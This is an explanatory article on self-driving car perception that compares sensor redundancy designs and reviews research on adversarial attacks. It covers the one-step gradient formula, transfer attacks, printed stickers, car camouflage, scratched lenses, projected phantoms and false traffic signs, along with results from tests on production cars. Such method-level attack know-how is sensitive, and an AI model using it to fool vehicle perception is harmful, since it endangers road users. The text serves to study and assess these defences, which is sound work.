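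*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A simplified example in the paper shows why engineers want sensors that fail independently. Three sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them, respectively. After allowing for the small sample, their estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If their misses are independent, a car that brakes when any two sensors detect a pedestrian would fail to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete car to the same standard would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times the number of encounters used to test each sensor.

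The saving assumes that the sensors are independent, so BMW's method also checks for influences they share. Even a weak factor belongs in the risk model if it affects several sensors. Other dependencies matter too. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop.

### Missed hazards and false braking

The benefit of an extra sensor also depends on when the car acts on its readings. The table below shows four rules for when to act. It assumes that the camera misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 harmless scene in 10,000, that lidar and radar each make both mistakes at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and that all the errors are independent.

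| The car brakes when an obstacle is detected by | Hazards missed | False braking in harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| the camera | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| the camera or the lidar | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 |
| both the camera and the lidar | 1 in 910 | 1 in 10 million |
| any two of camera, lidar and radar | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 830,000 |

If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects a hazard, it misses almost no hazards, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. This would happen often because harmless scenes are far more common than hazards, and hard braking at speed can cause a crash if another car is close behind. Braking only when both sensors detect a hazard solves that problem, but the car then misses eleven times as many hazards as it would with the camera alone.

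The two-of-three rule reduces both errors. It also addresses Tesla's complaint about radar and bridges, because a radar echo from a bridge won't stop the car unless the camera or the lidar also detects an obstacle. But the rule fails when two sensors are wrong about the same object, even if they are wrong for different reasons. Suppose a wooden board across the road is painted to look like the road behind it. The lidar detects the board, but the camera system may take the painting for open road, and radar waves pass almost straight through wood. The car then keeps going because two of the three sensors have found no obstacle.

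If only one sensor detects a hazard, the car can slow gently while it collects more readings, instead of braking hard or doing nothing. A false alarm then causes little disruption, although a fast car may not have time to respond so gradually to a real hazard.

### One combined view or two separate ones

Waymo's software combines data from its sensors before it decides what is there. Dolgov said that each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns raw readings into features, and that the system fuses these features into a single view. The sensors, he said, are "not backups to each other". Merging at this stage means that a dim shape in an image and a few lidar points may together reveal a pedestrian whom neither sensor's own detector would have found. But the network learns how much weight to give each sensor, so engineers can't easily predict what it will do when a convincing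 picture contradicts the lidar.

Mobileye designed its system so that radar and lidar could back up the cameras. Its *True Redundancy* describes one subsystem that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each of which builds a full model of the surroundings. The company has run two fleets of development cars to test the subsystems separately, according to its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*. The finished car relies mainly on the camera subsystem, and the radar and lidar subsystem adds safety.

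Shashua claims that this design lets the car continue on one subsystem if the other fails. He also claims that testing each subsystem takes tens of thousands of hours of data, while testing a merged system would take hundreds of millions. The difference arises because two independent subsystems that each fail once in 20,000 hours would fail together once in 400 million hours.

But testing the subsystems separately can't establish that independence. Suppose some condition makes both subsystems fail once in a million hours. It probably wouldn't occur in 20,000 hours of testing, yet it would make joint failures about 400 times as frequent as the calculation predicts. Mobileye still needs a long record of the two subsystems running together.

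Only the camera subsystem can tell whether a traffic light is red or green, so the other subsystem cannot back it up on that task, although Mobileye says that both sense "all elements of the environment".

BMW's design combines the two approaches. One channel fuses data from all the sensors and handles ordinary driving. Three other channels, each using one kind of sensor, check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two detect a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory. This keeps the benefits of fusion without hiding disagreements between sensors, but the carmaker has to build and maintain more software.

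### Cost, complexity and upkeep

In 2019 Musk called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary". The price matters more to him than to a taxi company. An extra $1,000 per car would add $1 billion to the cost of a million customer cars but only $1 million to the cost of a thousand taxis, and each taxi could earn fares all day. Contrary Research lists Waymo, Baidu, Zoox and Pony.ai among the taxi companies that combine several kinds of sensor.

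Waymo links the falling cost of lidar to its spread in consumer cars, though it gives no prices. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo vehicle, including its sensors, costs close to $60,000, and estimates Tesla's remaining cost advantage at roughly $20,000 per car. Neither company has confirmed those figures. Carmakers can also save money by using fewer lidars. In an older fact sheet, Mobileye said radar costs a tenth as much as lidar and proposed combining all-round cameras and radar with a single forward-facing lidar.

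Koopman considers lidar only the first question in a larger trade-off. A large fleet with cheap sensors pushes a company towards training methods that need little human labelling but enormous amounts of data. He uses one death per 100 million miles as a rough standard for human drivers. A dangerous situation that arises once in a million miles would occur a hundred times over that distance, so a system must be able to handle it. Koopman doubted that even Tesla's fleet would soon encounter enough of these situations, and thought driverless service was many years away. Tesla launched its driverless service sooner than he expected, but the service's mileage is still far too small to test his argument about rare events.

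Dolgov concedes that more sensors mean more complexity, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). The sensors have to stay aligned, for example. If a lidar is misaligned by half a degree, its reading of an object 50 m away lands 44 cm to one side, which may be enough for the software to assign a pedestrian the distance of the wall behind them. Lidars can also give distorted readings near highly reflective signs, and Waymo redesigned its latest model partly to avoid this.

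Every exposed sensor needs cleaning too, but a car with several kinds can cope better when one is blocked. Dolgov showed a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

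## The case that learned recognition is the weak part, whatever the sensor

Spare sensors can get a car with a blocked camera back to the depot, but neural networks still have to interpret each sensor's readings. Many researchers in machine-learning security think this step is the weak point. They argue that a network trained on examples comes to rely on patterns that usually accompany the right answer, and that an attacker can alter those patterns without changing the object. Adding a lidar gives the network more data, but more training of the same kind strengthens its reliance on whatever patterns the data contain.

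The argument comes from a decade of experiments, most of which began with ordinary photographs and had nothing to do with cars.

### How small changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They report that the search succeeded on every image they tried, with every network they studied. In photographs, the changes were too small to see. One network labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich", and another, trained to recognise cars, failed to recognise them in altered pictures that looked unchanged.

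Random noise did far less damage than designed changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still got about half of them right. Designed changes about a sixteenth as strong made every answer wrong. The researchers concluded that the deliberately altered images lay in "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit.

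A simpler account followed a year later, along with a way to make such an image in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the way engineers train a network. Training computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. An attacker can leave the network alone and adjust the image to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss shows, for each value in the image, whether raising it would make the answer better or worse, and how strongly. The altered image is

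x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the original image, and ε is the small, fixed amount by which each pixel value changes. The sign sets the direction of each change. It is +1 where raising the value increases the loss and −1 where lowering it does.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights are all about 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative, and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A single change then shifts the score by only about 0.000004. But if every change has the same sign as its weight, the total shift is

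150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel out. The typical total is then

√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The designed change has nearly 400 times the effect of a random change of the same size. A network can therefore work well despite the noise of a cheap camera and still fail on a designed pattern.

A shift of 0.59 changes the answer only if the right answer was ahead by less than that. In a standard two-class model, changes of 8/255 would shift the score by 4.7, enough to turn 91 percent confidence in the right answer into 91 percent confidence in the wrong one. A sharper camera doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the attacker more input values to change and the small effects add up, although the weights tend to shrink as the number of inputs grows.

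Goodfellow and colleagues tested the one-step formula on handwritten digits. A linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s got 1.6 percent of the original digits wrong and 99 percent of the altered ones. A deeper network got 89.4 percent of the altered digits wrong and was on average 97.6 percent confident in its mistakes. The changes were large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. The network's high confidence matters for driving because software that discards only low-scoring detections would have kept most of these errors.

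The 2014 paper argues that deep networks, though not linear models, behave enough like them because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. As evidence, it reports a test of a different type of network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored patterns. That network also made many mistakes on altered digits, but its average confidence when it was wrong was 1.2 percent. It was not a practical replacement because it could not recognise an object that had shifted or changed much.

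Later work found a flaw in this linear account. Many modern networks are exactly linear within small regions of possible inputs and change their behaviour at the borders, so researchers can count the borders between an image and its altered version. If the linear account were right, there should be few or none. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more borders in the harmful direction than in random directions, and concludes that the account's basic assumption is false. The one-step formula still works, so small aligned effects evidently do add up, but the network's behaviour around an image is not simply that of one large weighted sum.

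### Patterns that predict the right answer

The arithmetic shows how an attacker can exploit the weights, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as anything measurable in an image and call it useful if it tends to occur with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. The octagonal outline of a stop sign is robust because no faint change to the pixels removes it. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of stop signs would be useful but not robust.

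To find out whether such fragile features really carry information, they ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They took a photograph, say of a frog, and altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as something else, say a truck.
2. They labelled the altered picture "truck", although anyone looking at it would still see a frog.
3. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but pictures mislabelled in this way.
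4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. It should have scored about 10 percent, the result of guessing, if the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network. In a harder version, all the images in each class, such as frogs, received the same wrong label, so visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7 percent. Relying on anything a person could see would have lowered that score, so the network must have learned from the faint alterations.

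In the reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the robust features, and ordinary training then produced a network that resisted attack much better. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the dispute, points out that this network was also less accurate on natural images.

This seriously challenges Tesla's hope that more data will fix most errors. Elluswamy argues that the software does not yet extract everything the images contain. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a network may already be extracting too much, including patterns that an attacker can easily change. Recordings from millions of cars would contain the same patterns, which would still predict the right label. Training that rewards accuracy alone would not discourage the network from using them.

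The explanations conflict over the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues blame the kind of model, but in the reverse experiment the same kind of model became more robust when only the data changed, so the model can't be the whole cause. Goodfellow and colleagues also reject the idea that wrong answers occur only in rare pockets. When they gradually increased the size of a harmful change, the wrong answer persisted over a wide, continuous range.

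The features account has exceptions. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some of these errors must have another source. There is also no sharp line between what people see and what networks use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are small pieces of ordinary visible ones, while others are accidents of data collection. People shown altered images can also guess the machine's wrong label more often than chance, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

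Several causes are probably at work. The disagreement matters most to engineers looking for a fix. An attacker only needs to know that a search usually finds a harmful change, and all these papers agree on that.

### Fooling a network without access to it

The formula requires the network's gradient, and carmakers don't publish their networks. An attacker can instead design a pattern using a substitute network and hope it also works on the carmaker's.

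This often succeeds because networks trained for the same task make similar mistakes. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' tests, images designed to fool one digit-reading network also fooled a smaller network 20.3 percent of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors in the smaller network. Some patterns even carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time.

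The features account explains this by saying that two networks trained on similar pictures learn similar fragile features, so a pattern that manipulates those features affects both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the deliberately mislabelled pictures. The types that learned most from these pictures were also most easily fooled by patterns designed using the original network.

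The same similarity limits the protection a car gets from running several networks. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks started from different random settings. The group misread 91.1 percent of digits altered to fool all twelve and 87.9 percent of digits altered to fool only one. Tesla's two processors run copies of the same networks, which should be more alike than those twelve were. However, the twelve were small networks reading digits, and success rates vary so widely between pairs of networks that an attacker cannot count on images designed on a substitute network to fool the car's.

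### From image files to printed objects

To attack a car by altering an image file, someone would have to break into the car's computer. A printed pattern doesn't require that access, but the camera captures it from a different distance and angle in every frame, under changing light. Early printed examples often stopped working when the viewpoint moved, so some researchers concluded that real systems might be safe.

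Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this by searching for a pattern that works on average over many views. Their software repeatedly rendered an object with random positions, distances and lighting, and adjusted its surface to make the wrong answer more likely across the whole set. It also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors. A penalty for visible differences kept the object looking roughly normal.

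The researchers then 3D-printed an altered model of a turtle and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the pictures, a turtle in two and something else in the other 16. It labelled an altered baseball as espresso in 59 pictures and as a baseball in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of conditions a pattern has to survive, the larger the change has to be. A pattern that works from every distance at which a car might see it is therefore likely to be more conspicuous than the invisible changes in the early experiments. But visibility matters less on a road, because passers-by are used to stickers and graffiti on signs.

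The best-known road example is the stop-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). They filmed a stop sign from a moving car, cropped every tenth frame to the sign and gave it to a small road-sign classifier. The classifier read the clean sign correctly in every frame. When they covered the sign with a poster that subtly altered its appearance, the classifier gave the wrong answer the researchers intended in 100 percent of the frames. With stickers that looked like abstract art, it did so in 84.8 percent. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) later reproduced the sticker attack on the same classifier with a success rate of 95.6 percent.

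These results are solid, but they cover only part of what a car does. The researchers cropped the images to the sign themselves, so the classifier never had to find it in the scene. Software in a car has to detect the sign first and can then combine its readings over many frames. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that a separate team showed the stop-sign stickers did not fool leading object detectors of the time. All these early tests used research models, and none involved a production car.

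### Camouflage against six cameras

Modern driving software does more than classify one cropped picture. It combines several cameras into a single view of the surroundings from above. One objection, then, is that a pattern that misleads one camera might not mislead the software once the images are combined.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues designed a paint pattern to hide a car from networks that use six cameras, and their research suggests that it can (*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, October 2026). These networks build an internal map of the scene, then use it for several tasks, including detecting vehicles. The researchers searched for paint that disturbed the map around the car, instead of targeting the final detection score.

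In simulation, the pattern cut one network's detection score for the car from 0.618 to 0.191, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A search aimed directly at that network's detections lowered the score only to 0.564. The pattern also reduced the scores of four related detectors not used in the search, though one score fell only from 0.514 to 0.381.

The team then covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and recorded it with a six-camera rig. They tested three networks that they had not used in the search for the pattern. Of the cases where a network detected the car in ordinary paint, the pattern hid it in 51 percent on average, with a range of 42 to 64 percent.

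Some of the affected networks do a similar job to Tesla's occupancy network. They mark which parts of the ground are covered by vehicles, and the camouflage roughly halved their scores. But they were trained to mark vehicles specifically, and a network trained to mark anything solid might still register an obstacle. Lyu and colleagues did not test such a network.

The experiment used recorded images, so it did not test whether a car would have braked. A tracker can bridge an occasional missed detection but would have more trouble with a long run of them. Long runs might occur, because the camouflage's effect in the simulations depended heavily on viewpoint. The detection score fell to 0.001 at one combination of angle and distance but was 0.641 at another, slightly above the average for the car in normal paint. A car following the camouflaged vehicle at a steady distance could stay for some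 time at an angle and distance where detection is poor.

### A scratch that changes the distance

An attacker can also alter the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that small scratches on a lens or its cover can distort a network's estimate of distance. When headlights or a bright reflection shine on a scratch, it produces a streak in the image. If the streak falls near a vehicle, it interferes with edges, shading and other cues that the network uses to judge the vehicle's distance.

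The researchers tested three depth-estimation networks on recorded street scenes. Scratches designed to mislead the networks made vehicles appear up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent farther. On scenes and vehicles not used to design them, the scratches kept between 24 and 92 percent of their effect.

For the physical test, they mounted two cameras together, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one, and drove a car towards them. The scratches shifted the estimated distance by about 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night. The effect was strongest when the car was about 20 m away. In one daytime case, a network estimated the car's distance as 20 m through the clean cover and about 26 m through the scratched one. With the car's lights off at night, the scratches made almost no difference.

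Random scratches had less effect. For one network at night, they shifted the estimated distance by 3 percent on average, compared with 32 percent for scratches designed to make vehicles look closer. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Even so, it suggests that much of the error comes from how the network interprets a streak, and that ordinary lens wear is less dangerous than deliberate damage.

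Networks that detect whole objects in three dimensions were less affected, with average shifts of no more than about 9 percent. He and colleagues think the effect is probably smaller because these networks have learned typical vehicle sizes. The result therefore depends on what a network has learned, as expected from the security researchers' argument.

But the scratched lens also supports the case for lidar, because a lidar behind its own window would not have the streak in its data. The researchers also scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which then reported a surface about 2 m ahead when the real one was 21 m away. A stereo camera can calculate distance by triangulation, without recognising anything, so this failure may come from the damaged image alone.

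### Networks that read lidar points

The arithmetic of small changes applies to any learned model with many input values that an attacker can influence, whether or not those values measure light or colour. A network that finds vehicles in a lidar point cloud takes in the position of each point, and often the strength of its reflection. Engineers train it on labelled examples, much as they train an image network. If certain arrangements of points usually occur on cars, the network may learn to rely on them, and an attacker might hide a car by changing its shape or adding something to it.

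Lidar can measure distance reliably while the network interpreting its data still misidentifies objects. Forty points above the road could belong to a pedestrian, a bush or a cloud of spray, and the network can choose wrongly even when all forty distances are accurate. Radar has the same problem whenever a learned network interprets its data.

Lidar gives an attacker fewer values to change, though. If the weights are all of similar size, the advantage of a designed change over a random one is the square root of the number of values the attacker controls. Paint on a car that fills a tenth of the 224-by-224 image affects about 15,000 values, for an advantage of about 120. The same car might return 200 lidar points. Because each beam's direction is fixed, changing the car's surface mainly changes 200 distances, for an advantage of about 14. The attacker would need larger changes to get the same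 effect, and changes to an object's shape are harder to make and easier to notice than changes to its paint.

The theory shows that lidar networks can have this weakness, but measuring how severe it is on the road requires physical tests. Earlier attacks listed by He and colleagues include 3D-printed objects designed to fool cameras and lidar together.

The argument also doesn't cover software that uses lidar without learned recognition. A hand-written rule could stop the car for any dense group of points above a certain height in its path. The rule would have no learned features to exploit, and painting the obstacle would rarely affect it. But it would also brake for steam and drifting leaves, which is one reason engineers use learned networks. Supporters of lidar can fairly reply that the rule is still valuable as a backup, even if it's too cautious to drive the car.

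### Designed patterns and unfamiliar objects

A pattern designed to fool a network and a strange load on a lorry pose different problems, though neither resembles the training data. An attacker selects the pattern because it makes the network fail, whereas a network may handle an unfamiliar object well or badly.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit-reading network images of random noise, and it confidently reported a digit in 98 percent of them. Further training on such noise cut the error rate to zero, but it didn't protect the network against images designed to fool it. When the researchers altered the noise by one step chosen to mislead the network, it again reported digits that weren't there.

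Lyu and colleagues' simulations make it unlikely that unfamiliar paint alone would have hidden the camouflaged Audi. Five other camouflage patterns, designed to fool simpler detectors, left the main network's score between 0.559 and 0.593, not far below the 0.618 for normal paint. The new pattern had a much larger effect because it was found by a search aimed at this kind of network.

A large fleet's crash statistics reflect how well it copes with the more common unfamiliar objects. They are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attacks, which could suddenly become more frequent if someone published a pattern that worked.

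This theory also does not explain why a car might brake for a projected pedestrian or a poster of a stop sign, because nobody has to search for a harmful pattern to make either one. Security researchers can still call this braking a weakness of learned perception, but the evidence from adversarial patterns does not show that it is.

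## Whether printed patterns fool whole cars on the road

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it dozens of times, and the sign grows larger in every frame. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this would protect self-driving cars from printed patterns. They reasoned that a pattern might fool the car's neural network from one distance, but the network would read the sign correctly from most others, so a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still stop. Researchers still disagree about how often laboratory errors change what the whole car does.

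Lu and colleagues printed stop signs on A4 paper, some plain and some carrying a pattern, and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. From 0.5 m, a standard detector found 65 percent of the plain signs but only 29 percent of those with one type of pattern. From 1.5 m, it found 28 percent of the plain signs and 27 percent of those with the same pattern, so the pattern had almost no effect. The team then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove a car towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen. In one run, the detector reported a patterned sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

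The test was a weak one because the team had not designed its patterns to work at several distances, and the detector missed most plain signs from 1.5 m anyway. Moving farther away didn't always weaken a pattern's effect, either. With one pattern, designed to fool a sign classifier, the detector found 70 percent as many signs as usual from 0.5 m but only 23 percent as many from 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues called their experiment preliminary and asked whether anyone could design a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

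Two teams soon searched over many views to find patterns that fooled image classifiers. Athalye's team made a 3D-printed turtle, and Eykholt and colleagues made stickers for stop signs. In October, Lu's team reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers fooled a classifier but not detectors, which have to find the sign first. By December, three of that team's four researchers had found patterns that fooled detectors too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns that fooled two standard detectors, including patterns on physical objects.

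Changing distance was therefore not a reliable protection. But Lu's other point, that a car can act on many frames instead of one, had not been answered, and testing it required real cars.

### Tests on production systems from 2019 to 2021

The best-known tests are now history, because the companies have since replaced most of the hardware or software involved.

Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* in March 2019. The researchers tested a Tesla Model S with Tesla's hardware 2.5 and software from 2018. They placed three small stickers on the road surface at a junction. The car's software detected them as a lane marking, and with automatic steering on, the car drove towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was "not a realistic concern" because the driver could take over at any time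 with the steering wheel or brakes. That reply is reasonable for a supervised car, but it doesn't apply to a driverless Cybercab. Tesla has since replaced the computer and the lane-detection software.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. The researchers had no access to the car's software, and they designed the changes to the signs to be hard for people to notice.

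In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee described sticking about two inches of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read the number as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate until the test driver braked. Mobileye said the altered sign could mislead a person too. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced plans to change the existing cars. Tesla had already stopped fitting Mobileye cameras to new cars in 2016, and a newer Mobileye camera was not fooled in McAfee's limited tests.

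In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested driver-assistance systems with projected and displayed images. A Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5 slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the road, although its radar could not have detected a person there. A Tesla with the later hardware 3 stopped for a stop sign that appeared for less than half a second in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye 630 Pro, an add-on device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car, recognised a sign shown for an eighth of a second. Mobileye said there was no vulnerability, since the device had recognised an image of a sign. Tesla declined to comment on a car with altered internal settings, and its stop-sign function was still experimental at the time. Many customers still drive cars with hardware 3, but Tesla has since rewritten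 the software.

Takami Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to ordinary cars. They designed a road patch that looked like dirt and was meant to make the software steer the car out of its lane. On recorded motorway drives, it succeeded in more than 97.5 percent of cases and took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds they assumed a driver needs to react. In the test with a full-size Toyota, they fed steering errors from a simulation into the car's software instead of laying a patch on the road, and the car hit a dummy obstacle in every run. The researchers notified 13 companies, and ten replied that they were investigating. The maker of OpenPilot has since replaced both its device and its driving network.

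In successful road tests, Keen Lab used stickers that looked like a lane marking, McAfee used tape that made a 3 look like an 8, and Nassi used a projection that looked like a person. Lu's argument about distance hardly applies here, because a picture of a pedestrian looks like a pedestrian from near and far. None of these three inputs was found by searching for a network's weaknesses. Sato's patch was, but the team had full access to OpenPilot's public code.

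### Four recent cars in a car park

Two later studies by Ningfei Wang, Qi Alfred Chen and others examined how well patterns that fool a detector work against a complete driving system. The first, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), tested published stop-sign patterns on full systems that included tracking, planning and control. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026), its main result was that patterns that made a detector miss the sign more than 70 percent of the time could still fail to change what the car did. In the same 2023 study, cars broke the stop-sign rule much more often when the patterns were designed with the whole system in mind.

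The second study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), tested production cars. They borrowed or rented four of these five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a 2023 Toyota Camry, a 2023 Nissan Sentra, a 2023 Mazda CX-30 and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not say which car they left out or which result belonged to which car, as they had agreed with the manufacturers when they disclosed the findings. Two of the four cars showed the driver stop signs and three showed speed limits, including one that showed both.

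The team recreated three published methods for hiding signs, one each from Eykholt and colleagues' work on detectors, Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), and Jia and colleagues' *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They designed each pattern on two public networks, as substitutes for the cars' own. They then fixed the patterns to stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a multi-storey car park and drove towards them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

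The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public network, three times each. Only two combinations worked, both against the same car's stop-sign display, and each worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers for patterns tested on networks other than those used to design them. Jia's method had the highest published success rate, 89.8 percent, and had reportedly fooled a commercial car, but it failed against all four cars in this test. Eykholt's method, which had the lowest published rate, 18.9 percent, produced one of the two successes. A method's published success rate on research networks was therefore a poor guide to whether it would fool these cars.

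These results are reassuring about old patterns on ordinary cars, but less informative about an attacker who buys one of these cars and refines a pattern on it until it works. Wang and colleagues recorded the dashboard display, so they did not learn whether a car would have braked.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

While looking for an explanation, the team found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they have driven past its location. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had stood. The three cars still acted on the missing sign every time. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, or a stop sign stayed there until then. Ordinary tracking software drops an object from memory within about three seconds.

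Memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a pattern hides a stop sign in 70 percent of frames, and a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. If the car takes 20 frames and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08 percent

Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed, the car would need to detect the sign in at least 11 of the 20 frames, which would happen less than 2 percent of the time with the same pattern. Lu was right that using many frames can defeat a pattern, but the protection depends heavily on how the car combines them.

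Real frames are not independent, because two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same view. A pattern that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. If the 20 frames are equivalent to only four independent frames, the chance of hiding the sign throughout rises to 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. If the pattern either works in all 20 or fails in all 20, the chance is 70 percent.

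Wang and colleagues deal with this by dividing the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. The number of stretches is

m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car could normally detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise it. The chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is then the product of the pattern's success rates in all m stretches. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 m in about 2.2 seconds. With a 70 percent success rate throughout, the pattern hides the sign 45 percent of the time if t is one second, but only 0.03 percent of the time if t is a tenth of a second. The car tests showed that one second is enough, without showing how much less would do, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. The formula also treats neighbouring stretches as independent, which may make hiding a sign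 look harder than it is.

A pattern's success also varies with distance. The table shows how often each method hid a stop sign when its designers had full access to the network, and the estimated chance that it would hide the sign for the whole approach from 30 m.

| Method | Hidden at 25–30 m | At 15–20 m | At 5–10 m | Average over all distances | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 100% | 65.4% | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
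| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 99.2% | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 74.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

In the last column, an attack counts as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point, even at the last moment. This measure is too lenient. Eykholt's pattern hid the sign in practically every frame beyond 20 m. A car at 30 mph needs about 30 m to stop comfortably, and about 13 m even when it brakes hard. If it first detects the sign at 15 m, the attack counts as a failure, but the car may still have to brake hard or run past the stop line. Stored maps could help, because a car can begin slowing for a mapped stop sign before its camera detects it.

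The low speed in the car park also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. At 5 mph, they took about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. If the pattern's success rate is 70 percent and the car needs a full second to memorise a sign, the pattern has a 0.03 percent chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 26 percent chance at 30 mph.

Memory also doesn't explain why the results differed across the four cars. The car that didn't remember its stop signs resisted all six attacks, while the car that both attacks fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones must account for at least some of the failures. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't identify the causes without access to the cars' software.

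### Memory helps a false sign

A car that stores a real sign after one detection may also store a false sign after one detection. Suppose a car's approach to a sign has five stretches, and a pattern works half the time in each, independently of the others. A pattern designed to hide a real sign would hide it throughout in 0.5⁵, or 3 percent, of approaches. A pattern designed to make a false sign appear would succeed at least once in 97 percent of approaches.

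Wang and colleagues found the same reversal when they recalculated the results of Zhao's method. With full access to the network, its hiding pattern worked in about three times as many frames as its pattern for creating a false stop sign. But over a car's whole approach, the estimated success rate was 45.1 percent for hiding and 87.6 percent for the false sign. On six networks that the patterns' designers had not used, the rates were 12.4 and 64.2 percent.

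The team did not try false signs on the four cars, so these figures are only estimates for research networks. They fit Nassi's results, in which a fraction of a second was enough. Engineers could make the car detect a sign for longer before storing it, but then a pattern that hides a real sign for most of the approach would succeed more often.

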